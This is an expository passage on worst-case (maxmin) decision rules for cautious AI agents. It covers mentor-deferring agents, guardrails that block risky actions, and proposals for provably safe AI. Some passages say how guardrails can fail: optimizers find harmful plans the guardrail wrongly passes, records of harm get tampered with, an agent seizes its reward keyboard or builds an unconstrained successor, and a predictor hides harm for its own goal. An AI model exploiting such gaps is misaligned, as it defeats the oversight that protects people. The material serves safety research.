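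## Keeping a cautious agent from freezing

A maxmin agent can read all its sensors and follow its plan but still get nothing useful done. Critics call this paralysis, but the term covers several different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a reservoir above a town. Each day it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher when the town has water and does not flood.

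### When every action has the same worst case

The agent's uncertainty set might include a model in which a hidden crack destroys the dam tonight whatever the agent does. Every action then has a worst-case value of 0, so maxmin can't rank them. Unless the designer has given the agent a way to break ties, it may stand still, or it may open every gate and flood the town.

An exact tie is easy to fix, because the designer can delete any model that gives every action the same value. (The prior over partial hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism has the same effect.) A near tie is harder. Suppose that draining the reservoir before the dam fails would save a few houses, so draining is worth 0.02 in the crack model and normal operation is worth 0.01. In every other model, normal operation is worth 0.9 and draining is worth 0.3. A maxmin agent drains the reservoir, losing 0.6 in every other model to gain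 0.01 in the crack model. An agent that minimizes its largest regret would continue normal operation.

### When doing nothing wins by default

Maxmin does not itself favour inaction, but a maxmin agent can freeze if its designer treats the value of waiting, shutting down or leaving the controls alone as known. Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam. Leaving them shut is worth 0.6, and opening them is worth 0.9, or 0.5 if the riverbank is weak. The agent leaves them shut because 0.6 is better than the worst case for opening them. But the designer has included a risk of opening the gates and no risk of leaving them shut, since the 0.6 assumes ordinary weather. In a week of heavy rain, water would pour over the top of the dam, and leaving the gates shut would be worth 0.1. If the designer adds a model with that rain, and opening the gates is still worth at least 0.5 in it, the agent opens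 them.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes similar trouble for regulators who try to eliminate the worst case. These regulators have no probabilities at all, so the rule he considers is the cruder one of comparing worst outcomes. A regulator following it would ban a new technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million. Waiting for more data can also be deadly, as it was in the coronavirus pandemic, and the regulator may lack the information needed to work out how much harm a delay would do.

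Sunstein also imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and many lesser hazards with probabilities as high as 90%. It can eliminate any of them at a high price. If it follows the rule, it may spend everything on one catastrophe and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain. Taken literally, the rule can also give the society no reason to spend anything. If ten hazards could each destroy the society and it can afford to eliminate only nine, its worst outcome is the same whatever it does.

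The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited a chooser who has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with unacceptable possible outcomes. Sunstein doubts that choosers often care so little about gains, because real precautions are expensive. He thinks the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it sacrifices little. A designer can often judge both conditions without probabilities, provided someone has examined the "safe" option as skeptically as the others.

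### When the agent never finds out

Suppose the usual gate schedule earns 0.6 a day. A new schedule would earn 0.9 a day in one model and 0.2 in another, and the models are otherwise identical. The agent will run the reservoir for 1,000 days.

If the agent never tries the new schedule, it earns 600. If it tries the new schedule for one day and then keeps whichever is better, it earns 900 in the good model and 599.6 in the bad one. A maxmin agent refuses the trial because its worst case is lower, giving up a possible gain of 300 to avoid a possible loss of 0.4. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the trial's worst case is always 0.4 less than never trying. And since both models predict the same results under the old schedule, their weights never change and the bad model stays in the set. A Bayesian agent would try the new schedule if it gave the good model a probability above about 1 in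 750.

This looks foolish because the trial is reversible. If one day of the new schedule could permanently wash away a bank and leave the agent earning 0.2 a day from then on, the same trial would risk 400. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Trying either action risks the low reward, but ignoring either could mean missing the high one.

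Bayesian agents have a version of this problem too. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reports earlier work showing that a Bayesian agent may never find the best policy if its prior makes exploring seem not worth the risk. An agent that explores enough to be sure of finding that policy must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy the agent.

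### Options that nobody can compare

An agent can also freeze because its decision rule leaves some options unranked. In the 1980s the economist Truman Bewley proposed that a person with a set of probabilities prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them, and otherwise stays with the status quo, which he called inertia. In the reservoir example, an agent following Bewley's rule keeps the old schedule, just as a maxmin agent does. But if the new schedule were in force on the first day, Bewley's agent would keep it, while a maxmin agent would switch to the old one.

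The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has raised a related problem for charitable giving. Preventing malaria saves a child's life for roughly $5,000, while another charity grants a sick child's wish for about $7,500. But saving lives also affects population size, politics and perhaps the risk of human extinction, and Mogensen argues that the evidence doesn't support precise probabilities for these effects. If some plausible probability distributions favour one charity and some favour the other, maximality allows the donor to give to either. Mogensen claims only that nobody has given a good enough reason to dismiss maximality, not that it is correct.

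Mogensen's donor needs a way to choose between permitted options. A maxmin agent already has one, because it ranks options by their worst-case values. It freezes when those values tie or when they come from models it never gets to test. A tiebreaker would resolve the ties, but the agent could still freeze because of the untested models.

### A pessimist that asks a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent to avoid the problem of exploration by leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human operator or an existing policy known to be safe. The mentor can choose an action for the agent at any step. The agent doesn't know the mentor's policy, so it keeps a posterior over possible mentor policies and updates it whenever it sees the mentor act.

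At each step $t$, the agent fills its set $\mathcal{U}_t$ with its most probable world-models, up to the threshold $\beta$, and finds the highest worst-case value that any policy has over the set. Cohen and Hutter call this the pessimistic value:

$$Y_t = \max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{U}_t} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Next, it draws one world-model $\hat\nu$ and one mentor policy $\hat\pi$ at random from its posteriors and works out what that mentor would earn in that world, $X_t = V_{\hat\nu}^{\hat\pi}$. It also draws a positive random number $Z_t$. It hands the decision to the mentor if

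$$X_t > Y_t + Z_t \quad \text{or} \quad Y_t = 0,$$

and otherwise follows its own policy.

In the reservoir example, suppose the agent gives the good model of the new schedule a weight of 0.5 and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the mentor would use that schedule. It draws this pair one day in ten. Under this pair, the expected value of deferring to the mentor is 0.9 a day, compared with a pessimistic value of 0.6. If $Z_t$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the difference of 0.3 exceeds it 15% of the time, so the agent defers about once every 67 days. If the mentor uses the new schedule and it works, the bad model loses its weight and the agent adopts the schedule. If the mentor keeps to the old schedule, the agent learns that too and defers less often.

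The condition $Y_t = 0$ handles the case where all actions tie at the lowest possible worst-case value. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some small positive number, so a pessimistic value of zero can come only from models the agent hasn't yet ruled out. They prove that this happens a finite number of times.

They also prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually exceeds the mentor's or comes arbitrarily close to it, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The proof is by contradiction. If the value of the mentor's policy kept exceeding that of the agent's own by some fixed amount, the agent would keep deferring and would repeatedly see what the mentor's actions lead to. Models that predicted those results badly would lose weight until all the models left in the set made the same predictions about them. The worst-case value of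 copying the mentor would then be close to its true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, its own policy would have to be worth at least about as much.

The agent can also do better than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example where the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step, and heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

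But the comparison between agent and mentor starts from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell satisfies guarantees of this kind, because nobody could do better from there. Any assurance that the agent stays out of Hell has to come from Cohen and Hutter's other theorem.

### Never the first to cause a disaster

Let $E$ be any event that hasn't happened yet, such as the opening of the dam's emergency spillway. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem is

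$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

Here $w$ is the prior weight on the true world-model. The true model's doomsday twin is a model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. $c$ is the twin's prior weight divided by $w$.

Until someone opens the spillway, the truth and its twin predict everything equally well, so evidence can't change the ratio of their weights. If the truth's weight stays above $(1-\beta)/c$, the twin's weight stays above $1-\beta$, and any set that covers more than $\beta$ of the posterior must include the twin. Opening the spillway then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent doesn't open it itself. It prefers another action if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise defers.

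The argument can fail only if the truth's weight ever drops too far. This is unlikely, because a true model rarely predicts much worse than its rivals for long. The probability that its weight ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$. Suppose $w$ is 0.2, $c$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.9999. The twin stays in the set unless the truth's weight falls by a factor of 20, from 0.2 to 0.01, so the agent avoids being first with probability at least 95%.

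| $\beta$ | Lower bound if $w = 0.2$ | Lower bound if $w = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | None | None |
| 0.999 | 50% | 88.9% |
| 0.9999 | 95% | 98.9% |
| 0.99999 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The agent's model class only has to contain the twin, which it does if a program could recognize the event quickly enough. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it. The bound also covers many events together. If the truth's weight never falls too far, every twin with relative weight at least $c$ stays in the set, so the designer doesn't need to add up their separate risks.

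The difficulty is the size of $c$. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, the description of the event must be shorter than seven bits for $c$ to be 0.01. A description that takes 100 bits gives a $c$ of about $10^{-30}$, and $1-\beta$ has to be even smaller. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their agent would outperform a human, but they have in mind an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.99, which could exploit any pattern that is 99% likely to be real. At that setting, the safety theorem gives no protection unless $c$ exceeds 0.01, even if the agent is already sure of the truth. Nobody has shown that any single value of $\beta$ makes the agent both useful and safe.

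### What the theorems assume

The agent's model class has to include the true environment. Otherwise, it has no true model that keeps its weight and no twin that stays in the set. A class broad enough to include the truth in most settings may be too large to compute with. Even the approximate version of Cohen and Hutter's algorithm evaluates every possible history up to a limited horizon. With four actions, four observations and two rewards, there are about $10^{15}$ histories of ten steps.

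The theorems also hold only in the limit or over the agent's whole life, so the operator of a reservoir can't use them to predict whether the agent will match the mentor within a month or a century. In 2021, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* gave the first finite error bounds for an agent in general environments, but that agent only imitates.

A subtler assumption is that the mentor will be safe in whatever situation the agent hands over. In the coin example, the agent picks heads so often that an observer eventually becomes 99% sure the coin isn't fair, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every toss. The safety theorem still holds, so if the agent is very pessimistic, the mentor must usually make the toss that convinces the observer. Similarly, an agent might bring the reservoir to a level at which the mentor's normal routine opens the spillway. A mentor who would never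 have got into that position may not know what to do there.

Finally, the twins don't distinguish good events from bad ones. If heavy rain makes opening the spillway the only way to save the dam, the agent still gives opening it a worst-case value of zero. The agent also may not call for help as quickly as the designer would want in a real emergency. Suppose its best alternative has a pessimistic value of 0.05 and it draws a model in which the mentor would earn 0.8. It has only a 37.5% probability of deferring at that step, and less if it often draws other models.

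Cohen and Hutter argue informally that designers should be glad this blocks some novelties. In their example, an agent whose operators type in its reward may be unsure whether it is rewarded for satisfying them or for the number entered at the keyboard. A Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would not, because seizing the keyboard has little value in the model where reward depends on the operators' satisfaction.

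### Getting the same caution from one prior

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, the most direct successor to this one, uses a single Bayesian mixture of world-models instead of maxmin. It allows for the possibility of rewards as low as $-L$, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain and a great deal to lose, so they describe it as wearing golden handcuffs.

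If the agent gives probability $q$ to a reward of $-L$ at every step from now on, the expected value of anything it does is at most

$$(1-q) \cdot 1 + q \cdot (-L) = 1 - (L+1)q.$$

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best available value is −1 or lower. With $L = 999$, this is certain once the probability $q$ reaches 0.002. Much the same models as before contribute to $q$, those that predict ordinary rewards until some simple new event and disaster afterwards. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent's own policy is never the first to cause a given event. The required $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the event's description. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment.

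They also have a rate of learning. At step $t$ the agent starts a spell of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The number of steps, out of the first $T$, at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows little faster than $T^{2/3}$. (The comparison again starts from the agent's current position.)

Here too, there is a trade-off between safety and speed. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the total squared gap between the best mentor's value and the agent's includes a term of $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$. Since the total over $T$ steps can't exceed $T$, the bound is useful only once $T$ passes $216(L+1)^6$, or about $2 \times 10^{20}$ steps when $L$ is 999. The agent may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but nobody has tested it, and like its predecessor it is not computable in its exact form. Ebtekar and Cohen also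 worry that the agent could build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might then be unable to stop.

The result matters more than these limits for the choice between maxmin and its rivals, because it shows that a Bayesian agent can respect precedent in this way if its prior gives significant weight to large losses. Soares's advice to express caution through utilities works well in this case. The designer has to justify a value of $L$ instead of $\beta$, and needs the mentor either way.

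### How often the agent has to ask

An agent that calls its mentor every few minutes is still nearly paralysed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent cannot safely avoid asking often. If it asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even with a mentor who never causes one.

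Their proof divides the possible situations into so many small groups that the agent never asks about most of them. Knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent in another, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. An agent that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk 10,000 times has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving. The impossibility result doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter, who fix the environment and its prior weight before letting time run on. In the impossibility result, the environment can be harder for agents with longer lives.

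The outlook improves if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn and similar situations call for similar actions. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks for help when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor has recommended the action it would take. Both its added risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking go to zero as the number of steps, $T$, grows. But the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps require about 100,000 questions in one dimension and 720,000 in ten.

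In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ruins its prospects early doesn't get credit for coping well afterwards. They report that Kosoy obtained a guarantee of this type in 2019 for a finite number of states and hypotheses. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward as long as its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

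A long apprenticeship can't put an end to surprises either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent that asks for help whenever something simple and new happens will therefore never stop asking, though it will ask less and less often.

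### Smaller sets, safe defaults and limited trials

Without a mentor on call, a designer has to unfreeze the agent another way. The quickest is to remove models from the set. If the designer deletes the model in which the new gate schedule turns out badly, the agent adopts the schedule at once, but it loses the only warning it had, without new evidence. Deleting a model is reasonable when it was never credible, like the crack that nobody has reason to suspect, but it is reckless when the agent just hasn't tested the model.

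A default action avoids this, so long as it is safe in the agent's present situation. Switching off is a safer default for a chatbot than for an agent running a reservoir in a storm. Cohen and colleagues show why an agent can be unsafe even if it is kept close to a model trained to predict what a trusted person would do. After an unprecedented event, a Bayesian imitator can't be sure how the person would behave, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. The agent can then pursue nearly maximal reward while its policy stays close to the imitator's, as measured by relative entropy. More training data barely helps. They found signs of the same weakness in a language model that they fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, though the results were bad rather than catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which again requires a mentor.

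If the designer knows the largest loss a trial can cause, the agent can explore without a mentor. A day of the new gate schedule loses at most 0.4, so an allowance of 5 over the thousand days allows twelve such trials and guarantees a total of at least 595. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people chose to divide goods in a similar way, maximizing the average as long as nobody fell below a minimum. The agent would find a better schedule on the first day if there was one. But the 0.4 limit must hold in every model in the set. If a single day could wash the bank away, the loss might be 400, and the agent needs an engineer to inspect the bank before it opens the gates.

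## Using the worst model only to block actions

An agent with an allowance for trials already treats two kinds of loss differently. It can afford a day of poor reward, but not a washed-away bank. A designer can build this distinction into the decision rule. The agent maximizes average value, as a Bayesian does, and uses the worst plausible model only to rule out actions that are too likely to cause serious harm:

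$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, V_\nu^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{U}} P_\nu(H \mid \pi) \le C.$$

Here $H$ is the harmful event, $P_\nu(H \mid \pi)$ is its probability under model $\nu$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $C$ is the highest probability the designer will accept.

In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes a robot facing two doors. Under one theory, going left kills people and going right leads to cake. Under another theory that fits the data equally well, going left leads to cake and going right has little effect. A limit on harm and maxmin both send the robot right. The two rules can lead to different choices when the safe actions differ in value.

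Suppose the agent that runs the reservoir must choose a gate schedule for the rainy season. Model 1 has weight 0.9 and model 2 has weight 0.1. Both are in the uncertainty set, and the designer limits the chance of flooding the town to 1% a season.

| Schedule | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Average value | Flood risk in model 1 | Flood risk in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
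| New | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| High water | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.1% | 5% |

A Bayesian agent keeps the water high, and a maxmin agent keeps the old schedule. An agent with the limit rejects high water because of the 5% risk in model 2, then chooses the new schedule because it has the higher average value of the remaining two. The maxmin agent gives up 0.26 in average value to raise the worst-case value from 0.50 to 0.60, although the designer considers both schedules safe enough.

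Maxmin can also be less safe than the limit. If high water earned so much between floods that it was worth 0.70 in model 2, a maxmin agent would choose it and accept the 5% risk, but the limit would still forbid it.

### How a cautious model bounds the risk

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a rule of this kind as a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects the risky ones. The paper compares the agent's models to a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can fail because that member may be in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's estimate.

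Some models are much less plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a way to discount them. If the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, it can pick the model with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and use that model's harm probability. Suppose three models have weights of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and put the probability that an action causes harm at 1%, 20% and 90%. The products are 0.007, 0.058 and 0.009, so the guardrail uses the second model's 20%. With a threshold of 10%, it would block the action, while a guardrail that used the posterior average of 7.4% would allow it.

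Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data, the chosen model's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. The true model eventually has the largest weight, and from then on another model can have the highest product only if its harm probability is at least as high. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If the third model were true in the example, the real risk would be 90%, and the guardrail would keep using 20% until there was enough evidence to raise the estimate.

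An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it learns changes what it does next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues sort the models by weight and keep model $n$ if

$$w_t(\nu_n) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_t(\nu_m),$$

so a model stays if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability among the models it has kept. In the example, the third model is out if $\alpha$ is 0.05 and in if $\alpha$ is 0.005, which raises the estimate from 20% to 90%.

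If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is never too low for any action at any time. The proof, like that of Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, uses the fact that the true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its initial value. The guarantee covers all the agent's decisions together, so the designer doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among them.

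The assumptions are demanding. The agent must have a countable list of models that includes the true one, and must be able to calculate their posterior weights. The designer must also choose $\alpha$ without knowing the true model's prior weight. If that weight is 0.01, a 95% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ below 0.0005. If it is $10^{-30}$, $\alpha$ has to be below $5 \times 10^{-32}$, and the guardrail will include almost any model that the data haven't ruled out.

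If the true model is not among those the agent considers, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches flips of a fair coin but considers only two biases, equally far from fair in opposite directions. The relative evidence for the two biases follows a random walk, so nearly all the weight keeps shifting from one to the other forever.

### The exploding bandit

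Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated problem. In each episode, an agent chooses up to 25 times among ten options, whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible strings and updates the weights after each reward. If a reward exceeds a fixed level, an explosion ends the episode, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

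Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes. With $\alpha$ near 1, the worst-case guardrail for dependent data rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

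This is weak support for using the worst model instead of the average. But the test favoured averaging. The experimenters drew the hidden string from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the posterior average was as well calibrated as it could be. A fairer test of the worst-case guardrail would give the agent a bad prior.

At larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail's estimates were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem required. But the less dangerous actions accounted for this good overall record. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates were usually too low. A designer who tests a guardrail should therefore check its estimates separately for the most dangerous actions.

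### From the worst model to an honest average

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) made the guardrail part of a larger plan called Scientist AI, built around a system that explains data and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. The system could help scientists directly, or block another AI's actions when the probability of harm is too high. *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

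*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version so far. This version uses a trained predictor to approximate the posterior average and no longer searches for the worst plausible model. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold compared with staying silent. The designer sets this threshold low to allow for errors in the estimate.

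An averaging guardrail can be just as cautious as a worst-case one if its limit is low enough, because the average risk is at least $w(\nu)P_\nu(H)$ for every model $\nu$. If every model in the uncertainty set has a weight of at least 0.1, an averaging guardrail with a limit of 0.1% blocks everything that a worst-case guardrail with a limit of 1% would block. In the reservoir example, it rejects high water, which has an average flood risk of 0.59%, and allows the new schedule, which has 0.065%. But it would also reject a schedule with a 0.5% risk in both models, which the worst-case guardrail allows. The averaging guardrail can therefore be as cautious when the models' risk estimates differ only by being stricter than the worst-case guardrail when they are the same.

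The 2026 paper is mainly about a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that hides harm to reach a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this by multiplying the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training multiplied it by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that the share should be small because serious harm would take a rare, coordinated pattern of errors across many answers, and that training should not multiply it much because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. But they can't calculate either number directly.

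LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor, and proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can itself become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be as solid in practice and expect it to arrive too late to matter.

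### Proofs that cover a set of models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers show in advance, ideally by mathematical proof, that a system will stay within its limits. This requires a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces the proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

Worst-case reasoning applies to the parts of the world that nobody can model precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them. A self-driving car would then have to be safe whether a pedestrian waits at the kerb or steps out. The set still needs limits, because no car is safe around a pedestrian who might do anything.

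Britain's research funding agency ARIA has supported this work since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA cancelled a planned round of machine-learning research in November 2025 because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway.

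Ammann's May 2026 plan for the programme, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for that research into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann considers timely international agreement on the checks less likely than before, and the plan starts with cybersecurity. The tools should handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, as well as limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) more ambitiously proposes agents that learn formally checkable models as they act, but it describes a vision rather than a finished system.

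### Saying what counts as harm

Harmful advice is harder to recognize than a flood. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where people disagree about borderline cases and the effects depend on many facts about the user. A designer can instead use something measurable, such as complaints, but that measure may stop tracking harm once an agent has a reason to get around it.

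Defenders reply that the guardrail can keep several interpretations of "harm" in its set of models and block an action if it is too dangerous under any plausible one. This also offers some protection against tampering with records of harm. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider one model in which $H$ means that harm occurred and another in which it means that somebody recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the evidence fits both models equally well, so with a small enough $\alpha$ both probably stay in the set. If tampering counts as harm in the first model, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it.

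Dalrymple and colleagues add that the definition of a limit comes under less optimization pressure than the definition of a reward, because an agent can satisfy a limit completely and gains nothing by going further. That is true of the limit itself, but the agent still searches the permitted actions for the one with the highest reward. Suppose 5,000 harmful plans would each earn more than any safe plan, and the guardrail wrongly passes each with an independent probability of one in a thousand. The chance that it passes at least one is over 99%, and the agent will then choose a harmful plan. A guardrail that is reliable on randomly chosen plans may therefore be unreliable on plans selected by an optimizer.

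### Hard limits and small risks

A schedule with a worst-case flood risk of 0.99% passes and one with 1.01% fails, even if the second would earn far more. The limit also treats a flooded cellar the same as a flooded town if both count as $H$. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a risk curve, which helps with severity by setting a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size.

A Bayesian could avoid the limit's sharp cutoff by adding a penalty for floods. On the averages in the reservoir example, the new schedule beats high water if this extra penalty is about 15 times the value of a perfect season. The designer then has to defend the penalty instead of the 1% limit. A limit may be easier to agree on when people can't put a number on how bad the harm is but can say how often they would tolerate it.

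Permitted risks also add up. In the bandit experiment, even a guardrail that used the true model allowed frequent explosions when its threshold was 10%. Bengio and colleagues note that a 10% risk taken 25 times gives a 93% chance of disaster. A reservoir with a 1% flood risk each season has about a 39% chance of a flood within 50 seasons.

Comparing each action with doing nothing can hide risk that accumulates over many actions. Suppose every answer an AI releases raises the odds of some harm by 10%, and the guardrail allows an increase of up to 20% per answer. Each answer passes, because the baseline already includes the effects of the earlier ones. After 30 answers, the odds are about 17 times what they were at the start.

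In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address this problem with a separate limit on the total added risk of the whole deployment. They say designers must check or assume that the individual decisions respect this limit, and suggest dividing it into a budget for each release. For instance, to keep the reservoir's flood risk under 5% over 50 seasons, the agent could allow 0.1% a season. Applying the limit to a whole policy, as the formula at the start of this section does, deals with accumulation more directly, but requires the models to predict decades of floods instead of one season's.

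### When nothing passes

With a limit of 0.1% a season, the worst-case guardrail rejects the new schedule too, and the agent returns to the old one, as it did under maxmin. A stricter limit or a wider set of models brings back the paralysis this approach was supposed to avoid. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since some simple model may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, as with Cohen and Hutter's agent.

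In the bandit experiment, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every option, but an agent controlling a reservoir can't just stop during a storm. The 2026 guardrail relies on the assumption that abstaining is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis and a conservative default. One reasonable default is to take the action with the lowest worst-case probability of harm, which applies maxmin only to harm and only in an emergency.

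### A harm that no model contains

If every model in the set gives a dam failure a probability of zero, the guardrail will not block an action that causes one. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate prediction is not enough to make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through the agent's memory, its evaluation of outcomes or the way it carries out a plan. The 2026 Scientist AI argument likewise measures safety against the posterior, and does not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers.

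Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people inspect them. A designer can also account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most 0.1% per step, a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps is safe in reality with probability at least about 37%, which is a weak guarantee.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This seems right, but the dangerous AI might have an accurate model when the guardrail does not. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a related objection to Scientist AI: if a guardrail has to be as capable as the system it oversees, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted system. Bengio now proposes turning the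 trusted predictor into an agent. That would answer the objection, but the agent would still need a set of models that includes the dangers it is supposed to avoid.

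## Learning and computing with worst-case values

A guardrail or a maxmin agent has to learn which set of models describes its surroundings, then find an action with a high worst-case value in time to use it. Theorists have made progress on both tasks, but mostly in problems far simpler than those an advanced AI agent would face.

### Optimism about the hypothesis, pessimism within it

An agent that applies maxmin to every model it can't rule out may never try anything new, like the agent that refused a one-day trial of a gate schedule. Robust bandits give a cautious agent a way to learn. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions whose rewards the learner doesn't know. Kosoy introduced robust bandits as "imprecise bandits", and they are the simplest setting for the partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism.

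Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set of outcome distributions. The learner knows which hypotheses are possible, and one of them is true. On each round, the learner picks an action. An adversary called nature then picks any distribution from that action's set under the true hypothesis, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Nature can pick a different distribution each round and can respond to the learner's past behaviour.

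The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about nature's choices within it. Among the hypotheses that the evidence hasn't contradicted, it picks the one with the highest worst-case reward and takes the action that guarantees that reward. If the rewards are at least that high, the learner can keep using the hypothesis, even if it is false. If they are lower, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

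In the example of the questioner who may foresee the learner's answers, a correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses. Under the first, a bet wins with probability at least 1/2 on every round, so betting earns at least five cents a round on average. Under the second, a bet can win with any probability, so the most the learner can guarantee is zero, by declining. The first hypothesis guarantees more, so the learner starts by betting. If the questioner plays fair for a thousand rounds, the learner earns about $50.

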